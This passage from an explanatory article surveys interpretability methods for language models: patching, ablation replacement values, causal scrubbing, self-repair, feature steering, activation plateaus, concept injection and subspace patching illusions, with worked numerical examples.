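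The two tests can disagree completely. Suppose part C becomes active only if parts A and B both have their clean values. Restoring either one alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, but corrupting either one switches C off, so only corrupting identifies A and B. If C needs only one of them, only restoring identifies them, because restoring either one activates C, while corrupting either one leaves the other intact, which keeps C active.

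This can mislead an automatic search. In a case from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), C is active only when A and B are both restored, and the search restores one part at a time. Restoring A changes nothing, so the search classes A as irrelevant and leaves it restored. Restoring B then activates C, so the search includes only B in the circuit. If it had started with B, it would have included only A. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes combining the two directions to recover such structures in full.

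Restoring a part's saved activation also restores the results of the earlier computation that produced it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later unit responds to the two words together. Restoring the unit is enough to bring back "Prize", because its saved activation depends on both words. The head seems to do nothing when restored alone, although the model can't produce "Prize" without it.

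### Five replacement values

Researchers often want to know whether a part matters at all, rather than which of two facts it represents. They can then choose among several replacement values, which we can compare using an invented example. A unit's activation *a* is 2 for half of all natural inputs and 8 for the other half. It affects the output only through the sum ReLU(3 − *a*) + ReLU(*a* − 7). This sum is 1 in both cases, so the output doesn't depend on which of the two values *a* takes, and an ideal ablation would leave the sum at 1.

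| Replacement | Value of *a* | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 or 8 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 3 |
| Mean | 5 | 0 |
| Value from another input | 2 or 8 | 1 |
| Original value plus or minus 3, as noise | −1, 5 or 11 | 4, 0 or 4 |
| Constant chosen to change the output least | 2 or 8 | 1 |

**Zero.** For most parts of a model, zero is a value like any other and doesn't mean "nothing", and later layers may never have received it in training. The prompt is natural, but the internal state is generally one that no natural input would produce. In the example, setting an irrelevant unit to zero makes it look important.

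Mean ablation replaces a part's activation with its average over many inputs, which keeps the activation's usual level but removes its variation. Wang and colleagues used this method to isolate the indirect object identification circuit. But the mean can fall in a gap between the values that occur, so the resulting state may be one that no natural input would produce.

A replacement value taken from another input occurs naturally, but the rest of the run still reflects the original prompt. The combined state may therefore be unnatural in the strictest sense, because it is unusual for this class of input and context. It may even be a state that no input produces, as in the disc example from Grant and colleagues.

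When researchers use noise, they usually add it to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input words, and then restore clean activations one part at a time. The altered embeddings do not correspond to any words, so the input is unnatural, and every activation computed from it may be too. The amount of noise is also critical. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than the original experiments used, the model can still give the right answer, which leaves nothing to restore.

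**An optimized constant** is the single value that disturbs the output least, found by a computer search. In the example the search finds 2 or 8, but it doesn't require the value to be natural, so in a real model it could find one that no input produces and that happens to do little harm.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that earlier projects used zeros or means as replacement values. It favors values from other inputs because zeros and means may take the model too far from activations that can actually occur.

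### Noise and token replacement

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the method of corruption matters by comparing noise with token replacement, which swaps a key word for a similar one, such as one landmark for another. Token replacement keeps both the corrupted prompt and its activations natural, at least relative to the researcher's template.

Zhang and Nanda first tested a hypothesis from Kevin Meng and colleagues about how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Besides attention heads, each layer of the model has a block of ordinary units called an MLP. Meng's group had used noise and concluded that recall depends on the MLPs in the early-middle layers, at the last word-piece of the subject. Zhang and Nanda restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was two to five times smaller with token replacement,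 depending on how many layers they restored.

Restoring several layers together had also exaggerated the peak. In the original setting, with noise, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or restoring them all may stop corrupted information from passing through.

The second test used the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. In prompts where John gives something to Mary, the team corrupted the second "John" either by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary". The replacement makes "John" the right answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured probability, token replacement detected three of the four heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, and noise detected two. Token replacement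 also detected one of the three name movers, which copy a name to the output, while noise detected none. Noise did detect one of two heads that respond to repetition, which token replacement missed, but it made another such head look harmful, although earlier work had found that it helps.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupted the model's mechanisms as well as hiding information. On clean prompts, the name mover heads gave 58% of their attention to the right name. With token replacement, the pattern was the same but with the names swapped. With noise, the heads gave 26% to one name and 21% to the other. This is weak evidence of disruption, because the heads might also split their attention if the noise had only hidden which name was repeated.

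A follow-up experiment is more convincing. The team restored the outputs of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, which should have given the name movers the missing information. After token replacement, this restored the whole logit difference (104%) and brought the attention pattern almost back to normal. After noise, it restored only 49%, and the pattern stayed abnormal. Something else must have been wrong in the noisy run, though the team calls its evidence tentative.

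On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, however, token replacement gave more concentrated effects than noise. Two natural corruptions can also give different results. When the first mentions of both names were changed instead of the second "John", almost every method detected all three name movers. The two corruptions change different facts, so neither set of heads is the correct answer to which heads matter in general.

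Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between matched prompts over ablation in most situations. They advise using prompts that differ only slightly when exploring what each part of a model does. To confirm a proposed circuit, a researcher should use prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, then corrupt everything outside the circuit and check that the behaviour survives.

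### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses values from other inputs to test a complete hypothesis about a model. It starts from the idea that when researchers say a part "doesn't matter", they usually mean that its activation carries no information relevant to the task. They rarely mean that the output would stay the same whatever number they put there, since a large enough number would ruin it. Using the part's value from a random other input tests the usual meaning directly, because that value is within the part's usual range but doesn't depend on the current input.

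The method also replaces activations in the parts that matter according to the hypothesis. Suppose a model receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. If the input is (5, 6, 7), a researcher can replace A's activation with its value for (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. C's activation can come from any input. The researcher works backwards from the output, choosing at random among all the replacements that the hypothesis allows, and measures how well the model performs. If performance drops, the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

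Causal scrubbing takes each activation from a real input, but a single run may combine activations from many inputs. Liu and Chen describe it as a way to keep tests on distribution, while Grant and colleagues include it among methods that deliberately create divergent states. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the individual activations occur on real inputs but their combination may not. If performance drops, the replacements may have removed information the model needs, or they may have produced a conflict that never occurs in ordinary use. Redwood Research also acknowledges that some incorrect hypotheses can pass the test.

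### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a part's value. Deletion removes information about the input, while spoofing inserts misleading information. With spoofing, the model processes the input as if it were a different one or, if the new information conflicts with the rest, as if it were unlike any input in its training data. They argue that a part's importance should depend only on deletion.

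Their method replaces the part's activation with the constant

*a*\* = argmin E[*L*(output with *a* inserted, original output)],

where *L* measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the original one and E is the average over the task's inputs. A constant cannot carry any information about the current input, so deletion is complete. If another uninformative value gives a larger loss, Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing.

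We can extend the earlier invented example with a second unit, *b*, that always equals *a* on natural inputs, and add ReLU(*a* − *b*) to the output. This new term is zero on all natural inputs. If the researcher replaces *a* with its value from a random other input, *a* is 8 and *b* is 2 in a quarter of cases, and the output rises by 6. If the researcher instead sets *a* to the optimized constant, 2, the new term stays at zero whatever *b* is. The optimized constant therefore correctly shows that the output can be computed without information from *a*, while the random natural values suggest that it can't.

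Li and Janson found large differences between replacement values on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. For the median attention head or MLP, zero ablation increased the loss about 9 times as much as optimal ablation, which uses an optimized constant. Values from random other prompts increased it about 5.6 times as much, and the mean 3 times as much. Values from matched prompts with different names did almost as well as the optimized constant, at 1.1 times, but they require a suitable pair for every prompt. Values from random prompts increased the loss more than the mean did, even though they were natural values and the mean may not have been, probably because they often favored the wrong name.

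A weakness of optimal ablation is that the constant can carry information about the task as a whole. If most answers in a set of prompts are "Paris", the best constant might favour Paris, which would make the part look less important than it is. The search also selects constants only for giving the right output, regardless of how they produce it within the model. A small loss shows that the rest of the model can work without information from the part, but not that it normally does.

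### Interaction effects

The remaining difficulty arises even when each value is natural on its own. In a patched run, one part has the value from one prompt while the rest of the model processes the other, and the part's effect may depend on what the rest is doing. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total that later layers use, so information about the original prompt can always bypass the patched part.

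Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this produces an interaction effect, which needs four outputs to calculate. Let *Y*₁₁ be the output of the clean run and *Y*₀₀ that of the corrupted run. *Y*₁₀ is the output when only the part has its clean value, and *Y*₀₁ is the output when everything except the part does. Then:

- effect of corrupting = *Y*₁₁ − *Y*₀₁
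- effect of restoring = *Y*₁₀ − *Y*₀₀
- interaction = effect of corrupting − effect of restoring.

Suppose the output is the part's value multiplied by a value from the rest of the model. Both values are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Corrupting the part lowers the output from 1 to 0, but restoring it has no effect, so the interaction is 1. If both values are instead 0.9 in the corrupted run, corrupting the part lowers the output by 0.1 and restoring it raises the output by 0.09, so the interaction is only 0.01. The two tests nearly agree because the two runs are similar.

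For smooth networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how much the part's output changes between the two prompts, how much the information bypassing it changes, and how sharply the later computation curves. As they gradually moved the patched values of six heads from clean to corrupted, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

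They also ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by each effect and compared the rankings, where a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement:

| Task and change to the prompt | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed from singular to plural or back | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, names exchanged | 0.919 |
| Indirect object, three different names | 0.509 |

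In GPT-2 medium, the last figure fell to 0.15. A study that used only one of the two directions could therefore have identified quite different heads as important.

A less similar prompt is sometimes the better choice. When the names are exchanged, one name is still repeated, so this corruption reveals little about heads that detect repetition. None of the four heads that complete repeated patterns would rank among the top 26 by the effect of corrupting them. With three different names, one of the four ranks second. That head stands out with the less similar prompt because its contribution depends on other heads working normally, and this dependence produces a large interaction.

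The effects of corrupting groups of heads are even harder to predict. Corrupting the 26 heads of the indirect object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit helped the model while the circuit was working but favoured the wrong name when it was not, which adding up the effects of single heads could not have revealed.

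### Self-repair

A small effect is especially hard to interpret because later layers may compensate for what the researcher removed. Wang and colleagues found this in the indirect object circuit, where disabling the name movers caused backup heads to perform part of the same function. The model compensates within a single run and without any change to its weights, whereas the songbirds recovered over hours or days.

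Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that compensation replaces about 70% of the lost contribution. The estimate comes from research that named this compensation the Hydra effect. If a head normally adds 2 to the logit difference, later heads would add 1.4 more than usual after its ablation, and the researcher would measure a loss of only 0.6. A head that normally adds 0.8 and has no backup would seem more important. A head whose ablation has almost no effect may do almost nothing, or it may do a great deal that other heads can replace.

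The gap can be large, as it is for one name mover head in GPT-2 small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring this head in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by about 2.6, more than restoring any other head did. Corrupting it in a clean run lowered the difference by only 0.3, the twelfth-largest effect. Redundancy could explain the gap, though the team's tests on groups of heads gave mixed results. After they disabled all the name movers, one backup head's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and another went from harming performance to helping it. But three of the four backup heads that behave most like name movers had about the same effect as before.

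A model can compensate for an ablation without components dedicated to backup. The copy-suppressing head that McDougall and colleagues studied contributes to compensation through its ordinary function, so compensation alone doesn't show that the model learned to compensate as protection against damage.

Researchers can limit compensation with path patching, in which a change reaches only one chosen later part while the others keep the values they would have had without it. This isolates a direct effect but creates another mixed state, because most later parts do not respond to the change. Disabling parts in groups can uncover backups, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

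### Deleting parts of an input

Researchers met a similar problem earlier in methods that score the importance of pixels or words by deleting them. If a classifier stops recognizing a dog when a grey square covers its ears, the ears may have been important, or the classifier may have reacted to the unfamiliar square. A sentence with missing words can also be unfamiliar to a language model. Zhang and Nanda trace the general concern to work on these methods by Sara Hooker and colleagues (2019) and Peter Hase and colleagues (2021). Retraining the model on inputs with deletions would make them familiar, but the scores would then describe the retrained model, which may rely on different features. Filling the gap with plausible content avoids the grey square, but it can insert misleading information, just as a value from another input can in an ablation.

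### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Patching between matched prompts is now a standard method. *PatchLens* (2026) teaches the three-run procedure to non-experts, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies it to models that turn images and instructions into actions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that corrupting has become the default way to measure how important a model's parts are.

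The other replacement values remain in use. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes optimized constants alongside values from matched prompts. It starts each constant at the part's mean and adjusts it for up to 1,000 steps. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during AI training, can replace activations with zeros but warns that zeros are especially likely to produce unnatural activations.

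*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a clean value may not fit a corrupted context and recommends checking results on new families of prompts. It also suggests patching unrelated states as a control to help reveal when a patch scores well only because it disturbs the model. The detailed comparisons above mostly come from GPT-2 models released in 2019. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested newer models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, but they used GPT-2 small for their detailed analysis of individual heads because researchers had already mapped its circuit by hand.

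## Amplified features and steering in language models

Unlike patching and ablation, steering adds to a language model's activations instead of overwriting them. If **h** is the list of activations at one layer and word, steering changes it to

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**,

where **v** is the direction and α is the strength. Researchers usually apply this to the running total of the layers' outputs, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls the residual stream. Later layers then process the added vector much as they would the output of one more part. Steering is a popular way to test what a direction means, but the strengths that produce a clear effect are often well above those that occur naturally.

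### Where the direction comes from

A simple choice of **v** is a difference of means. The researcher averages the activations over prompts with some property, such as making a harmful request, and subtracts the average over prompts without it. Like an activation classifier, **v** can also reflect other differences between the two sets of prompts, such as length.

Much of a steering vector may be unnecessary. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied vectors that control whether a model refuses requests. They could remove up to 90–99% of a vector's entries and keep most of its effect, and some of the important entries were the same across steering methods. The unnecessary entries still move the activations. If all the entries were the same size, the full vector would move the activations ten times as far as a version with only 1% of them.

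Researchers can also take **v** from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few learned directions. The idea behind it is that models represent more concepts than they have units, so a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder approximates an activation as

**ĥ** = **b** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …,

where **b** is a constant and each **d** is a learned direction, called a feature. Each *f* is the strength of that feature for the current input. It is never negative and is usually zero. Training minimizes

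‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …),

so the autoencoder must stay close to the original activation while using as little feature strength as possible.

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, which can mislead them, as it did with the units of BERT. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, autoencoders got similar scores for interpretability and accuracy whether the language model was trained or had random weights. A feature can therefore look meaningful because of patterns in the text, even if the model doesn't use it. Steering is supposed to show that the model does use the feature.

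### A feature at 15 times its value

Suppose a feature's natural values run from 0 to 2, and later layers use it to compute a score

*y* = 0.1*f* + ReLU(*f* − 5).

The model refuses a request if *y*, plus the contributions of other features, is greater than 1.

| Feature value *f* | 0.1*f* | ReLU(*f* − 5) | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a typical natural value | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2, the highest natural value | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
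| 15 times 1 | 1.5 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 15 times 2 | 3 | 25 | 28 |

In ordinary use, the feature supplies at most a fifth of the score needed for a refusal. When the feature is set to 30, it causes a refusal by itself, and 25 of the 28 points come through a unit that no natural input activates. Even without that unit, the score would be 3, which is enough for a refusal, so a minor influence would still look decisive.

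Amplifying one feature can also weaken everything else in the activation. Language models typically rescale their activations to a roughly fixed length before each layer uses them. Suppose the rest of the activation has length 10 and is perpendicular to the feature's direction. The total length is √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2, when the feature's strength *f* is 2, and √(10² + 30²), or about 31.6, when *f* is 30. After rescaling, the rest of the activation is about a third as large when *f* is 30 as when *f* is 2. The rest includes most of what the model has computed about the prompt, so amplifying the feature may produce a behaviour by weakening a competing signal.

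Keeping *f* below 2 avoids both problems, although the value could still be unusual for the prompt. Grant and colleagues measured how far some interventions of this kind move activations from natural ones, and other researchers have tried projecting steered activations back onto the natural manifold.

### Feature strengths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to imitate the model's MLPs. For each prompt, they traced how the active features seemed to contribute to the answer, then tested this account by changing features in the original model.

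In one test, the team prompted the model for the opposite of "small", suppressed a group of antonym features, and inserted synonym features taken from a prompt for a synonym. The model then gave a synonym in English, French and Chinese. The team set the inserted features to six times their value in the synonym prompt, which they call an unnatural strength. In all three languages, the change began to work at about four times the value in that prompt.

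To suppress features, the team usually set them to a negative multiple of their original value. Features never naturally take negative values, so this also goes outside the natural range. It shows what happens when the model receives the opposite of a signal, which may differ from what happens when the signal is absent.

The required strength also varied with how well the inserted features suited the prompt. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". When the team replaced its features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". Replacing Texas with a place that is not a US state sometimes required greater strength. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit active for this prompt.

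Some interventions failed even at high strength. When someone asks about a person the model does not recognise, features for unfamiliar names help produce an answer such as "I cannot find a record". Activating these features in a question about Michael Jordan was apparently not enough to make the model decline to answer. Interventions in this part of the study generally required strengths that were quite high compared with the features' values on the original prompts. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the features and connections they had found were only part of the mechanism.

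A plausible explanation for high steering strengths is that the amplified feature is only one of several that represent the concept. Suppose the model represents "synonym" with six equally strong features and researchers have found only one. Setting that feature to six times its usual value gives later layers the usual total, if they add the six together. The model may then respond through its ordinary pathway. However, a hidden pathway with a threshold at four times the feature's usual value would produce the same result.

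### What a direction can do and what it ordinarily does

To claim that a direction causes a behaviour in ordinary runs, and not only that it can cause it, researchers need to know that the feature is active in those runs and that changing it within its natural range changes the behaviour. In the invented example, lowering *f* from 2 to 0 lowers the score by 0.2, which would prevent a refusal only if the total had been between 1 and 1.2. Such a test may therefore need many prompts to show any effect, so researchers may be tempted to change *f* by more.

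Lindsey and colleagues have some evidence from both natural activity and intervention. In one ordinary run, the model wrongly credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper. Features that normally signal a known answer were weakly active, and strongly suppressing them made the model decline to answer. Their natural activity makes it more likely that they contributed to the original mistake, but the size of the intervention makes it hard to say how much.

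Their experiments on rhyming poems provide stronger evidence. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, inserting features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the next line end with the chosen word 70% of the time.

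The team also tried suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding the "green" feature at each position in the prompt. This affected the final word only at the line break, where such features are naturally active. If the intervention worked only because it was large, it should have had some effect at other positions too. A hidden pathway might exist only at the line break, but it would then have to be in the same place where the model's ordinary activity already suggests planning. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, so the finding does not cover all poems.

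### Plateaus around natural activations

A model's output does not change in proportion to the size of a push to its activations. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping their length fixed. The output barely changed until activations from real text had been rotated about 40 degrees, but it began to change immediately when they rotated artificial activations, drawn at random with the same average and the same correlations between units. Real activations therefore seem to lie on plateaus, where small changes have little effect on the output.

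The experiment tested a theory of how models represent more features than they have units. The features' directions must overlap, so each active feature slightly disturbs many others. A model could remove this interference by suppressing small feature values, which would also suppress the effects of small random perturbations. The plateaus fit this prediction, but Heimersheim and Mendel warn that they may only show that GPT-2 behaves strangely off distribution.

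Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved gradually between the activations of two real prompts, **a** and **b**. After the first layer, they replaced the activation at the last word with

**a** + *t*(**b** − **a**)

for 50 values of *t* from 0 to 1, and measured how far the model's final activations moved. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in", little changed at either end, with a sharp jump between. For two sentences that differed only in "mist" and "dust", the change was close to linear, which the team took to mean that both lay in the same region.

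The team then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps became sharper in larger models and as training progressed, and models with random weights showed almost none. Models therefore acquire plateaus in training. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, though not in Gemma, and the jump was less sharp when they changed a later layer.

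Because of these plateaus, a weak push that has no effect is poor evidence that a model doesn't use a direction. But a researcher who keeps raising α will probably change the output eventually, whatever the direction. Tsai and colleagues described a similar problem in electrical stimulation. Plotting the effect against α, for the chosen direction and for suitable comparison directions, is much more informative than reporting a single strength that worked.

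The plateaus also show that an unnatural state can be harmless. An activation a quarter of the way between those of two unrelated prompts may correspond to no text, yet the model responds almost as it would to the nearer prompt. Conversely, a state made from familiar parts may lack this stability. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues built artificial activations from autoencoder features. These resembled real activations in one test of sensitivity but had no comparable plateaus around them. *Activation plateaus: where and how they emerge* (2025) offers a mechanistic explanation of plateaus and notes that they may have implications for steering.

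### The errors of sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder can disturb a model before anyone amplifies a feature, because its reconstruction **ĥ** never matches the original activation **h** exactly. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing residual stream activations in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size did, measured by KL divergence. He called the reconstruction errors pathological, and *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also discusses his finding. If he was right, autoencoders were missing or distorting something important to the model, and their features were a doubtful basis for steering.

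However, the comparison depends on how random errors are defined. As in the brain, a perturbation spread evenly over all directions lies mostly in those along which natural activity hardly varies. Heimersheim and Mendel had already found that such perturbations affected GPT-2 much less than random ones with realistic correlations.

Suppose that only 50 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small's residual stream affect the output, all equally. An evenly spread error has 50/768, or about 6.5%, of its squared length in those dimensions. An autoencoder error of the same length with 20% of its squared length in them would change the predictions about three times as much, since KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change. This ratio is within Gurnee's range, yet it requires only that the error be somewhat concentrated in directions the model uses.

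*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) repeated the comparison with an improved set of random directions, and the autoencoder's errors no longer looked pathologically large. The paper also weakened Heimersheim and Mendel's finding that pushing one real activation towards another has more effect than pushing it in a random direction. Heimersheim later wrote that the choice of random directions might explain much of that difference. The plateaus do not depend on this comparison, because the experiment that found them applied the same kind of random push to real and artificial activations.

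The reconstruction errors of sparse autoencoders are not random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector from the original activation, and that the passages larger autoencoders reconstruct poorly are mostly the same as for smaller ones. Replacing activations with reconstructions therefore introduces systematic changes unrelated to the feature under study. Adding α**d** to the original activation avoids these changes, though the direction **d** may itself be inaccurate.

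### Planting a concept and asking about it

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses steering to study introspection, the ability to report one's own internal states. Conversation alone cannot settle whether a language model has this ability, because the model could be imitating descriptions of introspection in its training text. Lindsey therefore added known concepts to the activations of Claude models and checked whether their answers reflected the change, a method he calls concept injection.

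To obtain a vector for a word, he recorded the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about" that word, then subtracted the average for other words. In a separate prompt, he told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. He added the vector to the activations from just before this question until the end of the answer. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and identified the concept correctly. Another language model graded the answers.

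Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the model. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The order of the answer matters because a model that had already written about oceans could infer from its own text that something had pushed it towards them. Reporting the injection first rules this out.

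The effect appeared only within a limited range of strengths. The model usually did not report weak injections. Very strong ones produced what Lindsey calls "brain damage", in which the concept took over the answer. With "vegetables", for example, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At still higher strengths, the text was often garbled.

He also ran several controls:

- The same vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", so they did not simply make it agree.
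- A different prompt invited the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It could then mention the concept without claiming an injection, but its detection rate was still 18% in 50 trials.
- Random vectors had to be larger to have any effect, and even then the model reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials.
- Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength, but the words that the model named followed no clear pattern.

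The last two results suggest that reporting an injection and identifying its content may be separate abilities. The model might respond to any abnormal state, then name whichever word the vector makes more likely. That would still be a form of self-monitoring, but it might play little role in ordinary use, when nobody is injecting anything. The weakness of random vectors does not rule out this explanation, because if they were spread evenly over all directions, they may have disturbed the model less than concept vectors of the same length, as in the autoencoder comparison. A follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tells the model that half of the trials are controls and grades detection separately from identification.

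The prompt also affected the results. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as if it were the model's own reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" into its activations before the reply, it accepted the word as intended. This suggests that its answer depended partly on its earlier activations, though the evidence again comes from an injection.

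Lindsey acknowledges that injection is unlike anything models encounter in training or ordinary use, and that it is unclear how the results carry over to more natural conditions. The experiments show that an internal state can cause an accurate report about itself, which ordinary conversation alone could not have shown. They do not establish that a model's everyday statements about its own reasoning are produced this way. In the earlier study, Lindsey and colleagues examined an ordinary exchange in which the model's explanation was not. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and, in parallel, working out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

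## Patches that succeed through pathways the model does not normally use

Steering often pushes activations further along a direction than any prompt does. Researchers can avoid this with subspace patching, which means running the model on a second prompt and copying only the activation's value along that direction, leaving everything perpendicular to it unchanged. This is more precise than patching a whole attention head or MLP. But even though the copied value comes from a real prompt, the patched activation may be one that no prompt produces, and a search for the most effective direction may favour such activations.

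Let **a** and **b** be the activations on prompts A and B, and let **v** be a direction of length 1. Patching from A into B gives

**b**′ = **b** + (**v**·**a** − **v**·**b**)**v**.

For example, suppose two units have the values (3, 1) on prompt A and (1, 5) on prompt B. If **v** is (1, 1)/√2, the patched state is (0, 4). The sum is now 4, as on prompt A, and the difference is unchanged from prompt B. Neither prompt gives the first unit a value of 0 or the second a value of 4.

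### Learning which direction to patch

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction from examples. The researcher starts with a simple algorithm that the network might implement and chooses one of its variables. For each pair of prompts, the algorithm predicts what the output for one would be if that variable took its value from the other. DAS patches the network along a trial direction, compares the output with the prediction, and adjusts the direction, but not the network's weights, to reduce the error. In its general form, DAS learns a new set of axes for the activation space and assigns a group of axes to each variable.

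Distributed alignment search (DAS) is usually scored by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs of inputs on which the patched network gives the predicted output. In two early experiments, DAS found perfect alignments, one with a variable for whether two things were equal and the other with a variable for whether one word's meaning entailed another's. But the representation of entailment could be split into representations of the words' identities, so even a perfect alignment did not establish what the network represented.

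DAS judges a direction only by the network's output. It will accept any direction that produces the right answer, whatever route the effect takes.

### A direction made of two useless ones

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that DAS can find a direction that the network does not normally use. This direction combines a disconnected direction, whose value varies from prompt to prompt but does not affect the output, with a dormant one, which could affect the output but has about the same value on every prompt.

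For example, suppose two units have values (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, and the output equals the second unit's value. The output is then 0 on both prompts.

| Patch from A into B | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second unit only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both units | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

The first unit differs between the prompts, and patching along the diagonal transfers half of that difference to the second unit. If the direction makes an angle θ with the first axis, the second unit changes by 2 cos θ sin θ, or sin 2θ, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search for the strongest effect will therefore weight the two units equally, and Makelov and colleagues prove the same in general.

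They also built a small network in which the misleading patch imitates a correct one perfectly. Given a number *x*, its three hidden units take the values (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals *x*. Patching the third unit from a run on *x*′ changes the output to *x*′, as expected. But patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives

((*x* + *x*′)/2, (*x*′ − *x*)/2, *x*),

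and the output is (*x*′ − *x*) + *x*, which is also *x*′. The outputs alone cannot distinguish the two patches.

Language models have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 units but affects the rest of the model only through the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's activation space therefore have no effect on the output.

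Makelov and colleagues tested the idea on the indirect object task. They patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the two names, such as "Mary and John" and "John and Mary". In Wang and colleagues' circuit, heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name to the name movers in later layers. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues found it contributed little.

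The team ran DAS on this MLP and separately on the residual stream just after it. They measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model, on average, gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, which is the aim of the patch.

| What the team patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
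| All activations | −8% | 124% |
| The learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of it that later computation can use | 14% | 128% |
| Only the part of it that later computation ignores | 0% | 14% |

In the MLP, the learned direction lost most of its effect when the team removed its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, all the patches except the last had similar effects. Every direction there can affect some later part of the model, so the team removed only the part that doesn't affect where the name movers attend, which is why the last figure in that column isn't zero.

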